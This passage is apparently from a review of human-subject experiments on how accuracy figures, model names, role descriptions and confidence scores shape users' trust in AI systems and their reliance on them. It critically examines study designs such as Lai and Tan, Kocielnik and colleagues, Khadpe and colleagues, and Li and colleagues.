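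The higher claim made people switch more only when the observed accuracy was also high. People seem to have given less weight to a claim that the evidence contradicted, which the simple Beta model doesn't allow for.

High confidence scores raised people's stated belief in the predictions more than any other factor, but didn't reliably change their behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have used the displayed score as a starting point for their own answer, since both were numbers between 0 and 1. A study that only asked people how accurate they thought the model was would have concluded that confidence scores matter most.

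### Why a claim of 50 percent can raise trust

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) found that people followed a model more when told it was 50 percent accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though a model with that accuracy is no better than a coin toss at sorting items into two equally common categories.

Participants in one study judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had made up the rest. A model classified 87 percent of new reviews correctly. Each group had 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews. The group working without the model got 51.1 percent right, no better than chance. The group that saw the model's verdict got 61.9 percent right, and the group that also saw its true accuracy got 74.6 percent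 right.

An accurate claim therefore helped a great deal here by reducing underuse. People who saw it followed correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones, so it didn't simply make them accept everything.

Lai and Tan then gave other groups false accuracy figures of 70, 60 and 50 percent for the same model. People followed the model a little less as the figure fell, but even those who read 50 percent followed it significantly more than people who saw its verdicts without a figure.

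The effect disappeared when the researchers added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" to the 50 percent claim. People who read this version followed the model about 10 percent less than people who read the percentage alone. Their trust and accuracy did not differ detectably from those of people who saw no figure.

Lai and Tan connect this to research on numeracy, in which ordinary people and even doctors had trouble interpreting numbers and acting on them. "50 percent accurate" may sound like a modest recommendation, whereas "5 out of 10" makes it easier to imagine the model being wrong half the time. But the participants saw the percentage and the frequency together, so repeating the low figure in any form might have had the same effect.

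Extra detail may also reassure people regardless of its content. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words in a review, as though those words explained the model's verdict, people followed the model more than when they saw the verdict alone.

Some accuracy figures may not raise trust. In Yin and colleagues' main experiment, which had about 400 people for each stated accuracy, a claim of 60 or 70 percent did not clearly raise trust compared with giving no figure. One difference between the studies is that these participants committed to an answer before they saw the model's prediction, while Lai and Tan's participants saw the prediction alongside the review. People who haven't yet formed an opinion may be easier to reassure.

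The clearer wording also made a false claim more harmful. The claim put the model's accuracy at 50 percent, when it was really 87 percent. People who read the frequency version of this claim were about 7 percent less accurate than people who read the percentage alone, presumably because they took it more seriously.

### Preparing people for a system that disappoints them

Inflated expectations can also lead people to give up on a system that would have helped them. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tried to prevent this with an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Clicking a highlight offered a shortcut for adding the meeting to a calendar. In pretests, people expected the assistant to be right about 75 percent of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50 percent to make sure it would disappoint most users.

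They designed three remedies for people to see before they used the assistant:

- An accuracy indicator gave the figure of 50 percent as a gauge, a number and a sentence.
- A set of examples showed four sentences from emails, how likely the assistant thought each was to be a meeting request, and which words had influenced it. One of the four decisions was arguably a mistake.
- A slider let people adjust the detection threshold. Moving it one way meant fewer highlights and more missed requests, and moving it the other way meant more highlights and more false ones.

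A first study tested whether the remedies changed expectations. It recruited 150 people, of whom 116 passed an attention check. Participants tried the assistant on four emails, said how accurate they expected it to be, saw one or more of the remedies, and answered again. Those who saw the accuracy indicator then expected about 68 percent accuracy, while those who saw only other remedies expected 79 percent.

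This is a real but limited gain in calibration. People who had just read that the assistant was right half the time still expected it to be right two thirds of the time. The examples may have made expectations less realistic. Among people who saw the examples but not the indicator, the average expectation rose from about 74 percent to 79, although the researchers didn't test that change. The examples made people feel that they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control, but people can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict its mistakes.

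A second study recruited 400 people and analyzed data from 325 of them. Each participant handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant, both of which classified 10 emails correctly. One version missed 8 meeting requests and produced 2 false highlights, while the other missed 2 and produced 8.

Afterwards, people estimated that the version with many missed requests had been about 58 percent accurate, and the version with many false highlights about 71 percent. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because designers commonly believe that visible mistakes annoy users more than hidden ones. The researchers think the difference comes from the effort of recovering from each error. A user can ignore a false highlight at a glance, but a missed request means reading the email closely and entering the meeting by hand. People therefore experienced the two versions very differently,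 even though the same accuracy figure would have described both.

The remedies improved acceptance only for the version that missed many requests. Acceptance was the average of five ratings on a seven-point scale, including how willing people were to use the assistant or recommend it. For the version that missed many requests, acceptance fell from 5.38 before use to 4.56 afterwards without a remedy, but only from 5.52 to 5.23 with a single remedy. People who used the version with many false highlights were hardly disappointed even without a remedy, and the remedies had no significant effect on them.

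These comparisons are fragile. The researchers had to exclude participants who saw several remedies together, because that group already differed from the others before using the assistant. That left about 20 people for each remedy in the version of the assistant that missed many requests. With that version, the slider clearly reduced the fall in acceptance, the accuracy indicator had a weaker effect that could be due to chance, and the examples had no significant effect.

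People may accept an assistant more readily without having a more accurate idea of what it can do. Someone who is happy to recommend an assistant that misses 8 of 13 meeting requests may have realistic expectations, or may be too forgiving. The slider, which had the clearest effect on acceptance, gave people no accuracy figure. Moving it apparently didn't change which version of the assistant they got, since the researchers had already assigned one, so a feeling of control might explain its effect. The remedies didn't detectably change how accurately or quickly people handled their emails.

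### Examples and warnings before 15 medical cases

An accuracy figure describes a system's overall performance, but people also need to know when to trust it. Examples of good and bad predictions or a warning about the system's limits might help them learn this. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested both approaches with 418 UK adults and an AI that judges whether a skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

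Each participant looked at 15 cases. Each case had a photograph of a lesion, a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a reliability score based on how familiar that kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10 percent of participants with the most accurate estimates could win a £1.50 bonus.

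Everyone received the same general information, including the system's overall accuracy, but the rest of the introduction differed across five groups. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw two confident ones, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

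People who received the warning gave predictions an average trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples. Ratings did not differ significantly between people who saw the warning and people who saw the same kinds of example without it, so the warning itself may not be responsible for the higher rating. But Lai and Tan's random highlights also raised trust, and a more detailed introduction may make a system seem more credible even when the details are unfavorable.

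Ventura and colleagues also randomly assigned people to one of five sets of 15 cases, each with a different mix of correct and incorrect predictions. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and a benchmark, such as the share of correct predictions in that person's set. On average, the set explained about 31 percent of the variation in the calibration of trust ratings, and the introduction explained another 3 percent. For estimates of accuracy, the figures were 33 and 3 percent. The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they heard beforehand.

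Part of this difference is arithmetic and would appear even if nobody reacted to the cases. If everyone rated every prediction 70, people whose set was 70 percent accurate would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose set was 50 percent accurate would be 20 points off. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration.

The ratings don't have this problem. The set explained 6.4 percent of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction added 5.4 percent, so the cases mattered only slightly more than the introduction. That isn't surprising, because people rated each prediction with its scores in front of them, while the introductions differed in only a few details that people had seen earlier.

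Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did, probably because participants never learned the true diagnoses. Participants could see when a prediction had a low reliability score, but they could not find out when a confident prediction was wrong, and the researchers had included at least one such error in every set. In terms of the Beta model, participants had no successes or failures to count. The speed-dating participants, by contrast, received a summary of the model's record after 20 cases, and it changed their behavior immediately.

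Even with the diagnoses, 15 cases would have given participants only a rough idea of the system's accuracy. If a system is right 80 percent of the time, an estimate based on 15 outcomes can be about 20 percentage points too high or too low by chance. The researchers also could not fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed from case to case, so they could have missed a small improvement.

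### What these experiments leave out

The five papers tested different tasks and measured different things.

| Study | Participants | Task | What people learned about outcomes | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 3,793 US crowdworkers in three experiments | Predicting speed dates | A summary after 20 cases | Agreement, switching, self-rated trust |
| Rechkemmer and Yin | 1,224 US crowdworkers | Predicting speed dates | A summary after 20 cases | The same, and belief in each prediction |
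| Lai and Tan | 80 US crowdworkers per group | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Answers to three practice reviews | Agreement, correct judgments |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 116 and 325 US crowdworkers | Handling emails with an assistant | Whatever they noticed in the emails | Expected accuracy, acceptance, satisfaction |
| Ventura and colleagues | 418 UK adults | Rating predictions about skin lesions | Nothing | Distance between ratings and benchmarks |

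Only Lai and Tan found that a claim changed how often people were right, and in their experiment following the model more nearly always improved accuracy. An inflated claim can do much damage only if the experiment includes a system that is worse than its users, at least on some recognizable cases. The speed-dating model with an observed accuracy of 55 percent came close to being such a system. But Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right only 53.6 percent of the time on the same dates, so following a bad model did them almost no harm.

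In most of these tasks, people also had no useful way to check an answer. They couldn't look up whether a stranger wanted a second date, and reading a hotel review more carefully doesn't help someone who can't tell real reviews from fake ones. The experiments therefore don't test whether an inflated figure makes people stop checking, the case in which the threshold model predicts the largest losses. The email task is an exception, since people could read the messages themselves.

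Participants also couldn't stop using the system. They had to look at every prediction, so an understated claim could at worst make them disregard the predictions. These experiments therefore don't test the closed loop in which people who distrust a system stop using it and never see its good results.

The results may not carry over to experts. If people compare a system's record with their own, as Yin and colleagues' analysis suggests, a radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time should react differently to an 80 percent accurate system than a crowdworker who is barely better than chance. Experts may also be readier to overrule good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) offers some evidence of this. Participants who saw an AI's answer without an explanation sometimes answered wrongly when the AI was right, tutors 20.6 percent of the time and online participants 13.4 percent. When the AI gave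 written reasoning, the two groups didn't differ significantly. The study compared kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how tutors would respond to an accuracy figure.

High stakes are even harder to study this way. A bonus of 10 cents an answer made no difference in the speed-dating task, but Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes might, as when doctors make life-or-death decisions. Serious consequences could make people check a claim more carefully, or more eager to defer to a system that sounds authoritative. Even in the melanoma experiment, people rated predictions about strangers' skin and didn't have to decide whether to see a doctor.

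## Experiments that change only the name, role or rank of a system

Most people never see an accuracy figure for the AI they use. Instead they hear vaguer capability claims, such as that a chatbot runs on a company's newest model, that it is an "assistant" or a "companion", or that there is a cheaper version for simple jobs. Researchers have tested the effects of these descriptions by varying them independently of the system. A few words can change what people expect and how they rate the system afterwards, but a flattering description doesn't always lead to a better rating. Only one of these experiments directly measured whether people accept wrong answers, and the description made little difference in that experiment.

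### One model under another model's name

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 US crowdworkers do three tasks with a language model after reading a page about it. The page gave the model's name, its release year, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of other models from the same company. Sometimes the page described a different model from the one people then used, so someone might read about GPT-5 and then work with the much weaker GPT-3.5.

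The researchers used three models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and paired every model with every description from the same company. This produced the nine combinations in the table, with 18 people in each.

| Model that people used | Page described the weakest model | Page described the middle model | Page described the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
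| Middle | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Strongest | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

Participants used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny phrases. Before and after the session, they rated how useful, easy to use, and intelligent the model seemed.

| Group | Usefulness and ease before use (1 to 5) | Intelligence before use (1 to 7) | Change after use |
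|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 | Both ratings fell |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 | Both fell slightly |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 | Both rose |

The gap in perceived intelligence came mostly from the undersold group. Overselling raised the rating only slightly above the matched group's, and that difference could be due to chance.

After people used the models, their ratings changed more when the description had been further from the truth. Morabito and colleagues say the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. They report the changes but not the final averages, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear. Any gap in favor of the oversold group would still be striking, because that group had used weaker models on average.

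The paper also describes the procedure oddly, listing the first questionnaire before the page about the model. If people answered in that order, the page can't have caused the initial gap. The order is probably a mistake in the write-up, since random assignment alone would produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence only about once in a thousand studies.

GPT-5 scored what people produced, and stronger models led to higher scores, while the description had no detectable effect. Morabito and colleagues point out that in tasks like these the model produces much of the result however people prompt it. When people must accept or reject advice, by contrast, a change in trust can directly change whether they get the answer right. The scores were also noisy, so a small effect of the description could have gone unnoticed. Three human raters agreed only weakly with one another (an average correlation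 of 0.30), and GPT-5 agreed with them about as weakly.

The description may also have changed how people prompted. In the letters task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages in quicker succession, while the undersold group sent fewer and longer ones and more often built on what the model had just suggested. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but differences between the models could also explain it. Nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so two thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest model and two thirds of the undersold group the strongest. People using a weak model have more reason to send short requests to try again. The researchers adjusted for the real model when they analyzed quality and changes in ratings, but not when they compared prompting styles.

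They also did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. They tracked 17 measures of behavior in each of three tasks, and two or three of those 51 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The initial gap in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009) would remain significant after a strict correction for 50 tests, but the gap in usefulness and ease (p = 0.029) would not remain significant after a correction for two.

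People's ratings rose most when they felt the model had met their expectations and had become more confident in working with it. The scored quality of their work did not predict how their ratings changed. This is not very surprising, because participants never saw those scores, and asking whether a model met expectations is close to asking whether one's opinion of it has improved. Still, the results suggest a problem for public leaderboards that rank models by users' preferences. If people know which model they are rating, its reputation may affect their ratings, which then become part of that reputation. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's name or measuring what people expected.

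### Low expectations and pleasant surprises

In the experiments by Khadpe and colleagues, participants rated a supposed chatbot better after use when the researchers had described it modestly. Participants planned a trip from Montreal by typing to the "bot", which was really one of five customer-support workers. The workers looked up flights and hotels in a small database and did not know how the researchers had described the bot.

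The first experiment had 140 participants. Some read that the bot was modeled after a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", others read that it was modeled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a control group read no description. A separate group of people had rated the professional and the executive as more competent than the toddler and the teenager, and the professional and the toddler as warmer than the executive and the teenager.

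| Average rating (1 to 5) | Competent description | Incompetent description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before use | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 3.69 | 4.39 |

Khadpe and colleagues explain this by the contrast between expectation and experience. A person who expects a toddler is impressed by quick, sensible answers about hotels, while a person who expects a professional takes the same answers for granted and notices when the bot apologizes for not knowing something. The competent descriptions left less room for a pleasant surprise, but they did not disappoint people on average, since those ratings also rose after use.

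The high-competence descriptions were not much of an exaggeration, since trained workers were giving the bot's answers. In a second experiment, with 120 people, those who had read no description judged afterwards that the bot was about as competent as a recent graduate. "Toddler" therefore understated the bot's competence far more than "trained professional" overstated it. The results are better evidence about the effects of underselling a good system than about overselling a bad one.

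The second experiment also compared five levels of competence. Average willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". Only the "toddler" score was clearly different from the others, but with about 20 people per description, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. A company might therefore gain little by calling its chatbot a student instead of a professional.

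Expectations of warmth had a different effect. People who expected a warm bot wrote more to it (an average of 101 words, compared with 82) and were more willing to cooperate with it. This is the evidence for assimilation, but it is partial because, after use, people rated the supposedly cold bot almost as warm as the supposedly warm one.

### Systems that did nothing

If a system does nothing, any benefit people report must come from something else, such as its description. In the first of two experiments in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, people solved 20 puzzles by rearranging letters into a word. Everyone got the same puzzles in random order, but three groups read different descriptions. One group read that an AI would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. Another read that an AI would adapt the puzzles to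 their stress, which it supposedly detected through a webcam. The third read that the puzzles would not adapt.

Of the two false descriptions, only the one about mistakes clearly raised people's expectations compared with the third group. It was also easier to check, because people could see whether an easier puzzle followed each mistake. Yet after 20 puzzles, those given this description still rated their performance higher than the third group did and agreed more that the puzzles had adapted, though they had performed no better. The researchers suggest that people noticed the easy puzzles that followed mistakes and overlooked the hard ones.

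The random order of the puzzles may have helped to fool participants. People tend to fail on hard puzzles, and the puzzle after an unusually hard one is likely to be easier, so a system that does nothing will often appear to help after a mistake. To test the claim, a participant would have to know how often an easier puzzle follows a hard one by chance, and few people would work that out during the task.

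In the second experiment, each participant attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam system and 40 without it. This time the webcam description raised expectations. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved about 24 either way, so the false description happened to make their forecast more accurate. Their ratings of performance fell after they did the puzzles, but by about the same amount with the AI as without it. They had apparently learned that the puzzles were harder than they thought, but not that the AI was fake.

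It may be harder to persuade people not to expect help from an AI. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested 66 people and analyzed data from 64. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and said which of two similar letters it was. They did this 200 times with a fictitious AI that supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, and 200 times without it. Half read that the AI was reliable and had improved people's performance. The others read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened people's performance and increased their stress.

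Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Averaged across the estimates they gave before and after the task, people put their scores at 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. The negative description did not clearly reduce this optimism, though the study could not rule out a moderate effect. On a seven-point question about overall performance, people who read the negative description answered about half a point lower than the others, a difference just short of the researchers' threshold.

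People also performed very slightly better when they believed the AI was on, answering 7 milliseconds faster and getting 90.1 percent of the letters right, compared with 89.4 percent. Practice improved their speed more, by 23 milliseconds from the first half of the session to the second. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, but the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on belief.

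Some people may not have taken in the negative description. In an online follow-up, 90 people read one, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those who had to answer correctly expected less from the AI but were still slightly optimistic. They averaged 4.6 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.1 among those who could continue regardless of their answers. They no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster.

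### Roles and motives

Some descriptions concern a system's purpose or supposed motives, and only indirectly how well it works. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) studied chatbots that offered mental health support. They told each of 310 people that their chatbot cared about them, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. Scientific American reported that people in the manipulative group were told the bot would act nice to sell a service. Half the people in each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

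People were least likely to believe the warning that the bot was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 44 percent of those who were told this believed it, compared with 88 percent of those who were told the bot was caring. People in the caring group also rated the bot's mental health advice as more effective.

In this experiment, the description also changed the system's behavior. People who thought the bot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, an effect that grew during the conversation. People who thought it was manipulative got less positive replies. The effects were weaker with ELIZA than with GPT-3. A claim about a chatbot's character can therefore lead to some of the behavior that seems to confirm it, which makes the claim unusually hard to correct by using the chatbot.

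The paper's abstract describes people who *perceived* a caring motive, not everyone who heard about one. Researchers can randomly assign which description people get, but not whether they believe it. People who dismiss a warning about manipulation may be more trusting to begin with, so we can't tell from their higher ratings what effect the description had.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a five-minute video or no video. The videos presented language models as machines, by explaining how they generate text; as tools, by explaining what they are good for; or as companions with intentions. Participants then rated how much they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

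The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But people who watched it did not trust the models' answers more. Their trust averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who watched the tool video. It seems people can believe a system has more of a mind without believing it gets more facts right. Someone choosing a research tool might even find the idea of a companion off-putting.

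Showing extra features had a similarly narrow effect. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post. Some saw a version that only summarized the post, while others saw one that also tagged the topic and checked facts. People noticed that the second version did more, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no reliable effect on how intelligent or trustworthy the assistant seemed.

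### Why the results differ

In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who had read an unflattering description of a system still rated it lower after using it, but in the experiments by Khadpe and colleagues, such people rated it higher. The table lists some differences between the studies that might explain this and the other conflicting results.

| Study | What the description was about | What people used | Length | Main result |
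|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Rank among similar models | Working models of different strength | Three tasks of at least 5 minutes | Ratings moved toward the truth, apparently not all the way |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Competence and warmth | A hidden human | About 15 minutes | The least competent description led to the best ratings |
| *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* | Help with puzzles | Nothing | About 15 and 40 minutes | False belief in the help survived use |
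| Kloft and colleagues | Help or harm | Nothing | About 17 minutes of trials | People expected help either way |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Motives | GPT-3 or ELIZA | 10 to 30 minutes | The caring description raised ratings |
| Chen and colleagues | Machine, tool or companion | No system, then prepared answers in a follow-up | Eight questions in the follow-up | Beliefs changed more than behavior |

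One likely reason is the size of the mismatch. A model from one generation earlier is mildly disappointing, and people may fit the difference into their existing opinion. A "toddler" that can compare flights from Montreal is too different from its description for that. This fits assimilation-contrast theory and would also explain why only the toddler stood out among the five descriptions.

People also need a way to notice when a system doesn't match its description. A trip is either planned or not, so Khadpe and colleagues' participants could tell that their bot worked. It is much harder to tell whether GPT-4 would have suggested a funnier phrase than GPT-3.5, or whether you would have solved a puzzle without the AI. When people can't make such a comparison, they have little besides the description to judge by.

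Kloft and colleagues' warning may have failed because it conflicted with what people already believed about AI. Many people expect an older model to be worse than a newer one, so they easily accept a lower rank, but they are less used to the idea that switching on an AI will make them worse at a task. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the two kinds of description in the same experiment, but Kloft and colleagues also think their participants were already biased in favor of AI.

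The length of use explains less, because it hardly varied. People spent less than an hour with the system in every study, and in the follow-up by Chen and colleagues they saw only eight answers. A sensible learner might still show a gap after three tasks, so the gap may not be a sign that impressions resist experience, as Morabito and colleagues take it to be. The earlier experiments with accuracy figures suggest that people may give a claim as much weight as seven past cases. If a model's rank carries the same weight and each task counts as one case, the rank would still account for 70 percent of people's belief after three tasks. The gap might have closed after a week.

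Working through just eight answers changed some beliefs about language models. In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, half of the answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. People who watched the companion or tool video and then worked through these answers credited language models with less ability to reason and remember than people who only watched the same video.

### Accepting wrong answers, or never trying the system

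That follow-up is the best evidence here about overreliance. Chen and colleagues showed 604 people the same videos or none, then gave them eight obscure factual questions with two possible answers each. A fictitious AI called Theta answered every question and explained its answer. The researchers wrote or selected the responses so that half were wrong. Half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction, such as saying both that people can dive at a sunken city and that the authorities have banned diving there.

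People chose Theta's answer about 75 percent of the time whichever video they had watched, with averages from 74.4 percent after the tool video to 76.6 percent after the companion video. They agreed with wrong answers at least as often as with correct ones, so a description had plenty of room to increase or reduce overreliance. The companion video changed people's beliefs about language models but did not detectably change how often they followed Theta's answers.

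The machine video did make people warier of contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with about 62 percent across all participants. This caution would not by itself make people right more often, because half of the self-contradictory answers were correct. It might help more in ordinary use, where contradictions are presumably a warning sign of error.

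Morabito and colleagues found a weaker hint of overreliance. In the letters task, the oversold group's final phrases were about twice as similar to the model's own wording as the undersold group's (0.32 compared with 0.17, where 1 is identical). This could mean overselling made people readier to accept whatever the model wrote. But the task had no wrong answer to accept, copying a good phrase isn't a mistake, and the two groups had mostly used different models. MIT News reports a worry that people who hear flattering descriptions of a chatbot will follow its incorrect advice, but the experiment measured people's opinions of the advice, not whether they followed it.

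In the placebo studies, the system gives no advice, so people can't make the mistake of accepting wrong advice. But they may keep using, or paying for, something that doesn't help them. Kloft and colleagues' results also suggest that a written warning does little to prevent this, at least if people can click past it without understanding it.

The clearest evidence on underuse comes from a third study by Khadpe and colleagues, in which 80 people read one of the four original descriptions but never used the bot. Their interest in trying it and using it long-term averaged 2.95 out of 5 for the competent descriptions and 1.5 for the incompetent ones. The "toddler" bot would therefore have attracted few users, although those who used it liked it. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 100 people try a "professional" and 60 percent of them keep it, while only 20 try a "toddler" and 90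 percent of them keep it. The professional ends up with 30 users and the toddler with 18, even though the toddler gets far better reviews. Satisfaction among users is thus a poor guide to the harm an understated claim does, because it leaves out the people who were put off.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers could attract people by describing a system as competent, then lower expectations once they start using it, for example by having a "professional" introduce itself as a trainee. They did not test this. It might well win and keep more users, but it adjusts the description for popularity. Calling a system a trainee when it is as good as a professional is inaccurate, and someone deciding whether to check its work needs to know how good it is.

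## Experiments that let users check a claim during use

People who hear a claim about a system before using it may learn how often it is right, but not which of its answers are wrong. Developers try to fill this gap by giving each output a confidence score, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", an explanation, links to sources, or a warning that the system does badly on that kind of case. In experiments, most of these additions changed how readily people accepted an output, but few helped people reject wrong answers without also making them reject right ones. Links to accurate sources did this, but most people never opened them.

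### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a capability claim about a single output. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers with a score of 90 percent are right. A user can't test this on one answer, because about ten of those 100 answers will be wrong even if the scores are calibrated. They would have to collect many answers with similar scores and check how many were right.

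In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. People in a pilot study were right only about 26 percent of the time. The label matched whether the AI was right on 8 puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on 7, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and medium on the other 5.

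Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was correct and by 2 points when it was reversed. The researchers measured overreliance and underuse separately, using odds ratios that compare each mistake with the correct response. A ratio of 1 means the mistake and the correct response were equally common.

- Overreliance here means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The ratio was 0.14 with fitting labels and 0.46 with misleading ones.
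- Underuse means keeping a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. The ratio was 0.54 with fitting labels and 6.29 with misleading ones.

Misleading labels therefore increased both mistakes, but they increased underuse much more. When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, people were far more likely to keep their own wrong answer than to switch.

Everyone in this experiment saw both kinds of label, mixed together. A high or low label fitted the answer in only 8 of 15 cases, so the labels were barely more informative than a coin toss. The experiment shows how strongly people follow confidence labels, but not how well they would do with reliable ones. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

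People rated the advice as more useful when the label was high (2.48 out of 4) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the label matched the answer made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A company that relied on user ratings would have a reason to inflate its labels.

Rechkemmer and Yin found that showing people a model's confidence scores didn't reliably change their behavior. But each participant saw either only high scores or only lower ones, which made it harder to pick out a doubtful prediction.

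### Telling people that the scores are wrong

One remedy for misleading confidence scores is to tell people about them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and its confidence score, and then decided again. People were right about 65 percent of the time without help. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

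In the first experiment, people practiced on ten photos without learning the answers. Only 29 percent of those with low scores and 26 percent of those with high scores then recognized the problem, no better than guessing among the questionnaire's three options. Even with the answers, ten photos would have been too few to settle the matter, because an AI that really was right 80 percent of the time would get 7 or fewer right about a third of the time.

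In the second experiment, people read before practice that their AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident". During practice, they also learned whether each answer was right, and how accurate the AI had been overall. About three quarters of those with misleading scores then recognized the problem. The table shows what people did on the next 30 photos, without feedback.

| Average score | Warning and feedback in practice | Did not switch to the AI's right answer | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Gain in accuracy (points) |
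|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 83% | 30% | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 73% | 28% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 73% | 41% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 80% | 32% | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 73% | 29% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 80% | 32% | 8.0 |

The third column seems to include people who had no reason to switch because they already had the right answer, so the differences between groups are more informative than the figures themselves. Without a warning, high scores led to more overreliance and low scores to more underuse. People shown low scores still switched to wrong answers about as often as people shown accurate scores.

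The warning about high scores reduced overreliance from 41 to 32 percent, but it increased underuse by about as much as low scores had, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. The warning about low scores had no significant effect on people's behavior.

One reason may be that the warning exaggerated the AI's overconfidence. Its example was an AI that claims 90 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A user who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence score of 80 would conclude that it was right 60 percent of the time, less often than the user was.

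This can't explain the results for people who saw low scores. They learned that the AI was better than its scores suggested, yet trust in its predictions was lower than in the first experiment (4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0). Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, so an overconfident AI seems arrogant and an underconfident one seems unskilled. Correcting a score may therefore require telling people that the predictions are as good as before. The experiments can't separate the effects of the warning and the feedback, because people got both or neither.

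In this experiment, every group became more accurate after seeing the AI's answers, including people given misleading scores. People given accurate scores probably ended up right about 77 percent of the time, more often than the AI alone.

### What readers infer from a model's wording

Even a calibrated score can be useless for finding errors. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time and gives every answer a score of 70 percent, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but users can't use them to tell which answers are wrong.

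Language models carry information that separates their right answers from their wrong ones, but little of it reaches the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this with 301 people and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Without seeing these probabilities, participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

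In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

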